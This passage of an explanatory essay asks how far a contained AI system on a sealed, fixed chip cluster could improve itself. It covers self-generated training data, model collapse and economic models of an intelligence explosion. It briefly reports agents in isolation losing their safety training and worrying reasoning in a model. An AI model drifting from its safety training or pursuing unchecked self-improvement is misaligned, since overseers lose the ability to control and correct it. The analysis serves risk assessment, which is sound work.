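Faster training could still speed up the search for better recipes. When the speedrun program took 45 minutes, eight chips could complete 32 runs a day. At 1.43 minutes, they can complete about 1,000. Each improvement therefore allows more trials on the same hardware, which might find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress accelerates by itself only if a 1% rise in efficiency increases the absolute rate of further efficiency gains by more than 1%. Otherwise, the percentage growth rate falls as improvements become harder to find.

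The speedrun's history suggests that they did become harder. By May 2025, about a year and 21 records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3, at least a 15-fold speedup. Over the next ten months, with trials at least 15 times faster than at the start, another 56 records sped up training by at most another 2.1 times, or little more than 1% per record. The number of people taking part and their effort also changed, so this isn't a clean measurement. But the first contributors could use many existing techniques, and METR found that later ones increasingly had to invent their own.

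AI may also be best at improving the parts of the recipe that matter less. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where checking a change takes few resources, as with the code that runs a finished model, and less with architectures, which take far more to test. They describe how this could cause a growth spurt that ends once the parts AI can't improve account for most of the resources still needed. Yet in Gundlach's analysis, one new architecture, the Transformer, was responsible for 72% of the progress at large scale, measured logarithmically. To find a successor, a contained system would have to succeed at the kind of search that its fixed budget suits least.

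## Learning without outside data

A model needs data to learn from, however efficient its training method. Containment cuts off new text and new examples from people, so a contained system that can change its own weights has to produce and judge its own training data. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, did this very successfully in 2017, when it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself.

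### AlphaZero and the rules of the game

AlphaZero began with random weights and the rules of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its neural network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move in a training game, the program uses these outputs to search ahead, and the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then moves the network's probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimates closer to the actual result. The next search uses the improved network, so it finds even better moves.

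AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, after four hours of training. It overtook the best shogi program in less than two hours and an earlier champion Go program in eight hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

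Training was this fast only because DeepMind supplied so many chips, with 5,000 generating games and 64 training the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. At the same speed per chip, the sealed cluster's 1,000 chips would need 20 hours. AlphaZero needed no human games, but it did need outside computing power and a learning method that people had designed.

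The rules of chess are close to an ideal verifier. Checking a finished game against them always gives the correct result with almost no computation, however strong the players become, and the program cannot change them. AlphaGo Zero replaced its best version only when a new one won 55% of their games. Its successor, AlphaZero, skipped such confirmation matches, which Turchin considered slow. It could keep updating a single network because the results of later games would help to correct a bad update.

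### Problems that Python can check

Most tasks a language model does have no such rules, but programming comes close to having them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and solve its own programming problems, with Python as the verifier.

In each round, the model sees a few earlier problems and writes a short new program and an input for it. Python runs the program twice and rejects it if it fails, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs. The model then attempts three kinds of problem: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples. Python checks every answer by running the code.

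The model earns a reward for each correct answer and for setting useful problems. A problem earns 1 minus the model's average success rate on it, but nothing if the model always or never solves it. A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded problems and answers more likely. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

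A model with 7 billion weights, already specialised in code, raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests by 10.2 points, from 40.2% to 50.4%. It finished 1.8 points above the best comparable model that had practised on problems chosen by people. The gain was smaller for a model with 3 billion weights, at 5.7 points, and larger for one with 14 billion, at 13.2. On tests that resembled the practice problems, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 training steps, while the other two continued. An early human-level system would be far larger, so it might gain more, but three models are little evidence for a trend, and a model from another family, with 8 billion weights, gained only 3.2 points.

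In Turchin's terms these gains are small. The odds of a correct answer rose about 1.5-fold for the 7-billion-weight model and 1.7-fold for the largest. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since every model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. After practising only on short programs, the 7-billion-weight model improved by 15 points in mathematics and 5 in coding, so much of the mathematics gain probably came from skills it had acquired earlier and rarely used.

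### Voting in place of a verifier

R-Zero, another system from 2025, needs no Python. It starts with two copies of a model, a questioner and a solver. The questioner writes mathematics questions, the solver answers each several times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. The questioner's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers match the most common one, and is reduced for questions worded like others in the batch. The questioner then writes new questions, and the solver trains on those where between 30% and 80% of its answers matched the most common one, with a reward for giving that answer.

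Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a model with 4 billion weights. Its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% after three rounds, then fell to 34.6% by the tenth.

Flawed questions were a large part of the problem. Li and colleagues checked samples with a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, and found that 76.5% of the questions were valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. The rest had flaws such as missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. The selection step increased the share of invalid questions, because a question with no proper answer tends to split the vote and so ends up in the training set. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed selection in the fifth round were valid.

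The researchers tested whether the invalid questions did any harm by training the solver on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions, one with 507 invalid questions and one in which GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them. The solver reached 46.5% with the version containing invalid questions and 49.9% with the repaired version. The questions also became repetitive, and three types made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's repetition penalty failed to detect this because it compares wording, so it split the most common type into 22 groups.

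The solver's answers also got worse. By the tenth round, the majority answer was correct for only about 2% of the valid questions, so the solver was learning almost entirely from wrong answers. *AERO* (2026) reports a milder decline with a different model and training method, with majority answers 35% accurate in the last of five rounds. It attributes the decline to the questions becoming harder.

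Voting strengthens whatever the model already tends to answer. If a question has two plausible answers and the solver votes nine times, the majority is right 73% of the time when each vote has a 60% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time when each has a 40% chance. *CoVerRL* (2026) describes a "consensus trap", in which answers become less varied and the model grows overconfident in its systematic errors. R-Zero trains on questions that divide the solver, where a vote is least reliable. Python doesn't have this weakness, because running a program gives its output no matter how hard that output was to predict.

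### Judging answers and producing them

Training on selected answers helps only if the selection favours correct ones. Without an outside verifier, a model must select the answers itself, so it can improve on its own output only where it judges answers better than it produces them. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 30% of the time. In four independent attempts, it gets at least one right 76% of the time. If it could always recognise a correct answer, choosing from the four would raise its success rate to 76%, while choosing at random would leave it at 30%.

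Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly. It then judges its own answers, accepting 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so 63% of the accepted answers are correct. If training teaches the model to reproduce exactly that mixture, its success rate rises to 63%, and it can repeat the process. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4, the ratio of the two acceptance rates.

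Real judges miss some errors more often than others. Suppose one convincing mistake accounts for 10% of the model's original answers and obvious mistakes for 60%. The judge still accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of obvious mistakes. The outcome then depends on how often it accepts the convincing one:

| Convincing mistake accepted | Correct at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
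|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 30% | 63% | 87% | 96% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 80% of the time | 30% | 55% | 69% | 73% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% of the time | 30% | 53% | 65% | 66% | 62% | 48% |

If the judge cannot distinguish the convincing mistake from a correct answer, progress stops at 75%. If it slightly prefers the mistake, performance rises and then falls, much as R-Zero's did. The convincing mistake becomes more common even in the early rounds, but the disappearance of obvious mistakes hides this. The numbers are invented, and different ones would change when the peak comes, but any judge with this preference would eventually reverse the gains if training continued.

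Language models seem to judge some qualities of their work better than others. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently. They also report that models are better at correcting themselves without help when checking an explicit requirement than when reconsidering open-ended reasoning.

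A model that trains on its own successful answers may gain no new abilities and only become more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Researchers call this sharpening. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tested for it during reinforcement learning on a trillion-weight model. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose at first and then levelled off, while the share it solved in a single attempt kept rising. The paper concludes that training first draws out latent abilities from the original training, and then makes the model use them more consistently.

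Sharpening can still save much computing time. If a model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, training it to succeed almost every time could let it solve nearly 20 times as many problems of that kind on the same chips. For problems it solves once in 1,000 attempts, the gain approaches the top of Turchin's range. But the gain applies only to problems that take many attempts and where success can be recognised, and it ends when the success rate reaches 100%. A contained system whose makers had already used extensive reinforcement learning would have less to gain.

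Learning without outside data can also make a model less versatile. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study in which models improved on single attempts but gave less varied answers and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. A model that always tries the same approach is less likely to solve a problem when that approach fails.

### Judges that keep improving

Newer systems have avoided R-Zero's collapse for at least ten rounds by improving the judge. Li and colleagues' R-Quest first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions. The solver's votes on validity then help determine the questioner's reward and which questions enter the training set. A frozen copy of the original model rejects questions that repeat another question's task in different words. The solver also continues to train on judging validity, and a version with a frozen validity judge did worse.

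*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) extended self-training to tasks with no single right answer, such as creative writing. A separate judge model trains alongside the questioner and the solver. Training the judge on its own scores might reinforce its biases, so the researchers give it pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. In some pairs, they rank the solver's answer above the questioner's, because the questioner has had no training in answering questions. In others, they rank an answer built from solutions to smaller tasks above one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

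An independent model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the first kind of ranking in 88% of cases in the first round and about 66% later. It agreed with the second kind in only 21% of cases at first but 70% to 80% later. The judge therefore learned from many wrong rankings until the solver could handle the smaller tasks reliably.

Both groups tested the same 4-billion-weight model, but on different sets of problems, so the scores are comparable only within each group's tests:

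| Tests by | System | Starting score | Best score | When it peaked | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | R-Zero | 46.2% | 49.1% | Round 3 | 1.12-fold |
| Li and colleagues | R-Quest | 46.2% | 51.9% | Round 10, the last | 1.26-fold |
| Chu and colleagues | R-Zero | 44.9% | 49.6% | Round 2 | 1.21-fold |
| Chu and colleagues | J-Zero with a frozen judge | 44.9% | 52.7% | Levelled off after about round 3 | 1.37-fold |
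| Chu and colleagues | J-Zero | 44.9% | 54.4% | Round 10, the last | 1.46-fold |

The result with the frozen judge supports the idea that a model stops improving once it reaches the limits of its judge. Training the judge added 4.4 points to the final score on open-ended tasks and 1.7 on tasks with checkable answers. These runs took little training, since each round of J-Zero had only 28 steps across the three models. But none of the models has more than 8 billion weights, and Chu and colleagues did not test models that already had extensive training in reasoning, which an early human-level system probably would have.

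Both systems started with help from other models. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the examples used to train R-Quest's solver to recognise invalid questions, and J-Zero's judge was an existing model that other developers had trained to rate answers. A contained frontier system would have no stronger model to consult, but its developers could leave it a set of human-checked problems.

Some plateaus come from a shortage of training material rather than a poor judge. *RemoteZero* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images of the Earth's surface without labelled answers, reports that test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, but the last round added only half a point. It attributes the plateau mainly to the fixed set of training questions, because the model improved again when the set grew. A contained system could write more questions about the images it has,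 but it couldn't obtain new ones. *MM-Zero* (2026) avoids this limit by having the system create its own images, and reports that scores were still rising after five rounds. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to search for information, using questions the models write themselves. It relies on an external search environment, so a sealed system could use it only with a stored library.

### The argument for a lasting outside signal

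The mathematics of training on one's own output suggests that some outside correction has to continue. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, start with a model that trains a successor only to imitate it. Let Q be the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs, and R those of its successor. The successor's average training loss is

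H(Q) + D(Q, R)

where H(Q) measures how unpredictable the original model's outputs are. The successor cannot change that term. D measures the mismatch between the two models and is zero only when R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, with no improvement at all.

In practice the copy is slightly worse, because the successor is trained on only a finite sample. If it copies the frequencies in N outputs, the chance that two of its outputs differ is on average 1 − 1/N times the original model's. An output with a probability of 1% is missing from a sample of 100 about 37% of the time, and once it is lost, no later generation can recover it by copying. Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse.

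Behaviour that the reward doesn't measure can also change. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites an experiment in which an isolated society of self-evolving agents gradually lost its safety training. Zhao and colleagues occasionally noticed worrying passages in one model's reasoning, even though Python checked every answer.

Outside data can prevent this drift. If a share α of each generation's training target comes from a fixed and correct outside source, the fraction of the original error that remains after t generations is

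(1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αₜ)

The error can still fall towards zero even if the share of outside data does too, provided that the sum of the shares grows without limit. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error falls to 1% of its initial size after 99 generations and continues towards zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, whose sum is finite, more than half of the error always remains. Zenil and colleagues explicitly reject the stronger claim that every generation needs some fixed minimum of outside data. For finite samples, they add that sample sizes must grow fast enough for the outside data to outweigh random error.

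This argument assumes that the successor only imitates, but the systems above also reward some outputs and discard others, which can make the successor better than the original. Zenil and colleagues accept this and treat whatever does the selecting as part of the system that needs explaining. By their account, the rules of chess, a proof checker and a program's measured running time all provide independent correction. Such a signal has to be outside the model's control, but it can come from inside the contained environment, so cutting the network connection does not by itself remove it.

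The argument risks becoming circular if every successful method of selection counts as an outside signal. R-Zero is a fairer test because its votes come entirely from the model. It improved for two or three rounds, so a loop without outside correction can make some progress before it fails. R-Quest fits the argument better than it first appears to, because 10% of its solver's training material in every round came from the original set that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled. J-Zero is the hardest to reconcile with Zenil's view. Its judge began with outside training but then learned only from pairs produced inside the loop, and the system was still improving after ten rounds. This shows that a good initial judge can support more progress than voting, but not whether the progress can continue without further correction.

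### Consequences of old facts, and new facts

Zenil and colleagues also use the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing data cannot add information about whatever the data describe. Like Mahoney's result about programs without input, it limits what a system can know but not how well it can perform. For example, the factors of a large number are determined by the number itself, but finding them may take an enormous amount of computing.

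The paper gives the example of a list with one marked item. The full list shows which item is marked, and naming one of 1,000 items takes about 10 bits of information. A program that has had time to inspect only half of the list has, on average, about 5.5 of those bits. With more computing time, the program gets the rest without any new data.

Mathematics offers much of this kind of knowledge. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 AI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A contained system with a proof checker could do the same and train on the checked proofs.

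No calculation can establish whether an untested drug is safe if existing data leave the question open. Genewein and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the supply of training data, and suggest that AI may overcome a shortage by learning from its own interactions with simulations and the real world. A contained system would have little access to the real world, but it could still use simulations, with the limits that Lenat pointed out.

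Without outside data, AI research is harder than mathematics but easier than medicine. A model usually cannot deduce from published papers whether a new architecture will train better at scale, so it has to run the experiment. Unlike a drug trial, that experiment can run on the sealed cluster, and its result is new evidence that the model did not generate itself. However, as in the search for better training recipes, the cluster has time to run only a few such experiments.

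## The whole loop with computing power held fixed

Faster code, better training recipes and self-made training data could each help a contained system find its next improvement. Economists have modelled the whole loop, in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI, with a fixed supply of chips. As thought experiments about a sealed laboratory, these models show how strong the feedback has to be for progress to speed up by itself, but they don't identify which improvements remain to be found.

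### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues describe the laboratory with three quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level. Capability, C, is how good the resulting models are. Research effort, R, combines the work of people and AI systems with the computing power for experiments. In simplified form, efficiency grows at a percentage rate proportional to

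R^λ / A^β

where λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. If researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1.

Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capability by c%, and that 1% more capability raises research effort by b%. Research effort is then proportional to A^(bc), and the growth rate of efficiency to A^(λbc − β). Growth speeds up as efficiency rises only if λbc is greater than β, which is the same as

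(λ/β) × b × c > 1

The left-hand side is the loop gain, which measures how strongly an improvement leads to further improvement. It is the product of the return to research (λ/β), the response of research effort to capability (b) and the response of capability to efficiency (c). If the loop gain were below 1, progress would slow down even in a laboratory run entirely by AI, so full automation would not necessarily lead to Good's intelligence explosion.

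Past growth gives an estimate of the return to research, λ/β. If efficiency grew at a steady rate while research effort rose, the two terms in the first formula must have cancelled out, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, tripling the training computation added about 7 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, c is about 6.5 on a scale where each point is an equal percentage step. The loop gain then exceeds 1 if one more point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's loop gain would have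 exceeded 1 if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

There are almost no data on the actual response. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. To reach the threshold, researchers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

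### A loop gain of about 0.6

A response of 9% per point, multiplied by 6.5, gives a loop gain of about 0.6. Suppose a better harness permanently makes the laboratory's research 10% more productive. Efficiency is then eventually 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. The resulting better models add another 6% to research effort, and later rounds add 3.6%, then 2.2%, and so on. With compounding, the total approaches 27%, so the feedback makes the original gain about two and a half times as large before the additions become negligible.

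The advantage from a single discovery that doubled efficiency overnight would fade in a different way. Research effort would rise 1.5-fold, but if ideas also became twice as hard to find, efficiency would then grow at only 76% of its previous rate. The laboratory would keep the doubling but gradually lose part of its lead over where it would have been without the discovery.

A loop gain below 1 still allows large improvements, though they take longer. The table shows how long the laboratory would need if efficiency initially tripled each year and each doubling of efficiency made further percentage gains twice as hard to find. People and chips stay fixed throughout:

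| Loop gain | Tenfold efficiency | Thousandfold efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 8 years | 909 years |
| 0.2 | 6 years | 285 years |
| 0.6 | 3.4 years | 34 years |
| 1 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.2 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

Reaching the bottom of Turchin's range therefore doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration, but reaching the top within a few years requires a loop gain close to or above 1. If the laboratory used a tenfold gain in efficiency to train a better model, that model would score about 15 points higher on the Epoch index, nearly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

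The loop gain of 0.6 is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high, and a twofold uplift would halve the loop gain to 0.3. Estimates of efficiency growth vary even more. With the fourfold uplift, the loop gain is 0.2 if efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, the estimate for small-scale training, and 1.2 if it grows tenfold a year, a 2026 estimate that covers every kind of algorithmic progress. Since some past gains depended on growing computing budgets, the lower figures may be more accurate for a sealed laboratory. But Cunningham and colleagues add that developers with growing budgets had little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed budget.

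The gain in research productivity from each capability point also appears to be rising, which an average over 16 points doesn't show. If most of the uplift came from the last few points, each point could now add more than 15%. For example, if productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, each would have added about 19%.

### Growth spurts

Even a loop gain above 1 might produce only a growth spurt, which ends when the parts of the process that AI can't improve hold it back. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two necessary components whose computing costs add:

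1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose two components each use half of the resources, and AI improves only the second. By Amdahl's law, making it ten times as efficient gives a 1.8-fold overall gain, and no improvement to it can give more than a twofold gain.

The feedback weakens long before that limit. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second component raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the component has improved tenfold, another 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%. If the loop gain for that component starts at 1.5, it falls to 1 once the component is twice as efficient. Progress on the component then stops accelerating, with the whole process only 1.33 times as efficient as at the start. Rapid growth can also end because a component has little room to improve, as with a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity.

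More efficient code for running models creates a second loop, since the same chips can then run more AI researchers. The effects of the two loops add together, so they could produce an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. But the second loop seems weak at present. When METR measured how much further agents could speed up NanoGPT training, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. When people did the work, each 1% speedup cost roughly $2,500, and returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, but it suggests that running twice as many copies of a current model may add little once they have found the easy improvements.

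### If AI replaced every researcher

The research organisation Forethought makes a broader case, which starts when AI can do all of the research at an AI company. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the idea with a simplified example of a laboratory with one AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the AI becomes efficient enough for the same hardware to run two copies.

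If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take the laboratory 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the third takes 4.5, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this second pattern continued without limit, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months.

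r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. It is 0.63 in the slowing laboratory and 1.7 in the accelerating one. Because research effort here rises in proportion to efficiency, r is also the loop gain. Historical estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and the estimate for image recognition is 1.4. Eth and Davidson thought r might be 1 to 4 for AI software today, but lowered this to about 0.5 to 2 for a laboratory with constant hardware.

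They also calculated that if the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in under a year. A slowing loop could therefore reach well into Turchin's range, but only because the first doubling is so fast. If the first doubling took a year, the same 30-fold gain would take about ten years.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated how far such a process might go. They assumed that AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much intellectual labour. Their simulations drew values from these ranges:

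| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Tenfold efficiency gains left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speedup is far below 900 because parallel researchers duplicate work and experiments still need computing power. Estimates from surveys and simple models range from about 10 to 28, and Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a lower median.

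They reached their median for r by adjusting the image-recognition estimate of 1.4. They doubled it because a more efficient training process can also produce a more capable model, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They reduced it to 3 because computing power for experiments would be fixed, to 1.7 because there would be no new scale of hardware to create new opportunities, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen by 2030. Whether the result exceeds 1 depends on these judgements. For example, the doubling is a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Multiplying by 1.7 instead of 2 would have lowered the final figure to about 1.0.

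Estimates of the distance to the limits are even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first such AI might take 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They add guesses about how far a better learner with better data could surpass the brain. The largest documented gain they cite is about a hundredfold over three years, for training models to GPT-2's level.

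In about 60% of the simulations, software improvements alone produce more than three years' worth of overall AI progress in one year, and in about 20% they produce more than ten years' worth. Three years of recent progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. By that measure, a laboratory that starts with 900 times its former labour is more likely than not to achieve a gain at the top of Turchin's range within a year.

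Most of this speed comes from the initial jump rather than from later acceleration. At the median values, the initial eightfold speedup shortens the first doubling of software from three months to 11 days, and each later doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Ten doublings would take between three and four months with or without that acceleration.

Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. Their model has no pauses for people to check the results, and it assumes that better software will keep improving capabilities as it has in the past. They also warn that earlier, less capable systems will already have found many of the easy improvements. A separate simulation that included those systems gave similar odds of three years' progress in one year, but only because it started with less advanced software, which left more room for improvement.

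Until AI can do every research task, its progress depends on both its capability, meaning the share of those tasks it can do, and its efficiency, meaning how much work each chip produces. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both have to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do eventually limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks.

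Both central estimates meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but it occurs in only 49% of Tadepalli's simulations because the range for efficiency is wide, from 0.45 to 2.52. When simulations are ranked by the speed of efficiency progress, acceleration never occurs in the slowest fifth and occurs in 85% of the fastest fifth. These odds don't account for the computing power needed for experiments and training, which could prevent acceleration in cases that otherwise meet the condition.

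### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers can produce ideas quickly, but testing them takes computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI progress could accelerate through software alone. The objection's strength depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for experiments, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution. Suppose thinking and experiments start out equally important, and the amount of thinking rises 100-fold while experiments stay fixed. With an elasticity of 2.58, research output rises about 35-fold. With an elasticity of 1, which Davidson and Houlden assume, it rises tenfold. With 0.5 it doubles, and with zero it doesn't rise at all.

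Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per researcher, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58.

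But a useful experiment may need to be nearly as large as the leading models, which have grown enormously. The price of an experiment that size rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments relative to the size of leading models, the estimated elasticity became −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought cannot replace experiments at all.

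The data can't show which estimate is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing. This implies that the number of leading-scale experiments never changed, and they accept that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

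With an elasticity below 1, progress in their model accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. A fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI, which they consider fairly implausible. With an elasticity above 1, progress accelerates as long as the benefit of more research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The sealed cluster has time for only about 200 trials a year if each uses a thousandth of the original training computation. A more efficient recipe would allow more trials on models of the same ability. But if the system used the recipe to build a better model, trials close to that model's level would take as much computation as before, so the cluster could not run more of them.

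Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the problem. AI researchers could remove bugs before starting a trial, choose trials more carefully and stop each one as soon as its result is clear. They could also concentrate on prompts and harnesses, which don't require large training runs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation, so small trials can sometimes replace large ones. In interviews for the scenario *AI 2027*, researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in their computing power would slow their progress by only 40%. This guess suggests some room to substitute thought for computing power, but it concerns a modest change and doesn't show that a hundred times as much thought could keep finding gains with the same number of trials.

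*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise describes the evidence on computing power as mixed. It concludes that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to leading training runs, but that nobody knows whether they do.

### The delay before a gain returns

An improvement helps find further improvements only after the system has tested and installed it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to the loop. His condition for amplification resembles that of Cunningham and colleagues, and he expresses it as a reproduction number, like the number of people each infected person goes on to infect in an epidemic:

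χ × a / σ

Here a is the amount by which better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and installation, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one cycle to the next. If operators reject or fail to install half of the useful changes, a has to be twice as large to compensate.

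The delay limits how fast improvements grow, but not whether they grow. With a reproduction number of 2, the effect of an improvement can at most double in each cycle, however much research the laboratory does. With a half-year cycle, it could grow fourfold in a year. On the sealed cluster, where training a replacement takes five years, it could double at most once every five years. An 18-day run to adjust the existing weights would allow much faster growth, and harness changes could return their benefits within hours, but only while enough improvements of those kinds remained to keep the number at 2.

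Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could train three times as fast and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulations, the chance of fitting three years of progress into one year barely changed. But they started with a company that could already train its models in a normal development cycle. The sealed cluster would need a 20-fold gain in efficiency just to retrain its model in the three months that the original training took.

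Burtsev also stresses that feedback can matter without amplification. In one of his scenarios, the reproduction number always stays below 1, but with feedback, capability gets halfway to its limit in about 21 years instead of 24, and four fifths of the way in 74 years instead of 96. He chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, so these times are not forecasts. In the scenarios where the reproduction number does rise above 1, it later falls below 1 again as the remaining improvements get harder to find.

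### A laboratory with no researchers

The first difference between these laboratories and a single contained system is that the system has no people working with it. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% measures how much AI helps people who set its tasks, judge its results and decide what to try next. A system that has to do all of this itself might improve much less from one more capability point if that point helped it write code but not choose experiments.

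Tadepalli's model shows how much the missing people could matter. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the output of the human researchers alone, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ here is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With his value of 0.61, AI that can do half of the tasks could raise output at most about sixfold, and AI that can do 90% of them about 370-fold. But both limits are proportional to the number of people. Ten operators who helped with research would have a hundredth of the limit of 1,000 researchers, and with no people at all the limit is zero until AI can do every task. That is too strict for a real system, which could attempt tasks it does badly instead of leaving them undone. Still, the last few tasks would slow it far more than they would slow a company whose staff could take them over.

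Forethought's laboratory has no human researchers either, but it has the computing power of a leading company and 900 times that company's former labour. The sealed cluster runs only 125 copies. If they worked at human speed and replaced 1,000 equally able researchers, progress would start slower than before, rather than eight times faster. The copies would also share chips with the experiments, whereas in most of these models each has its own fixed supply.

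The system would also lose what it could have learned from other laboratories. Burtsev shows that several laboratories can sustain growth together even if none could do so alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to further gains worth 60% of the original at that laboratory and 50% at the other. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so improvements grow each round. If the connection is cut, each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.6, so its gains shrink each round.

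## What AI companies measured in 2026

Unlike a sealed system, Anthropic and OpenAI keep adding chips, collect new data and employ thousands of people. Both use their own models to help build the next ones, and in 2026 both published figures on how much this helps.

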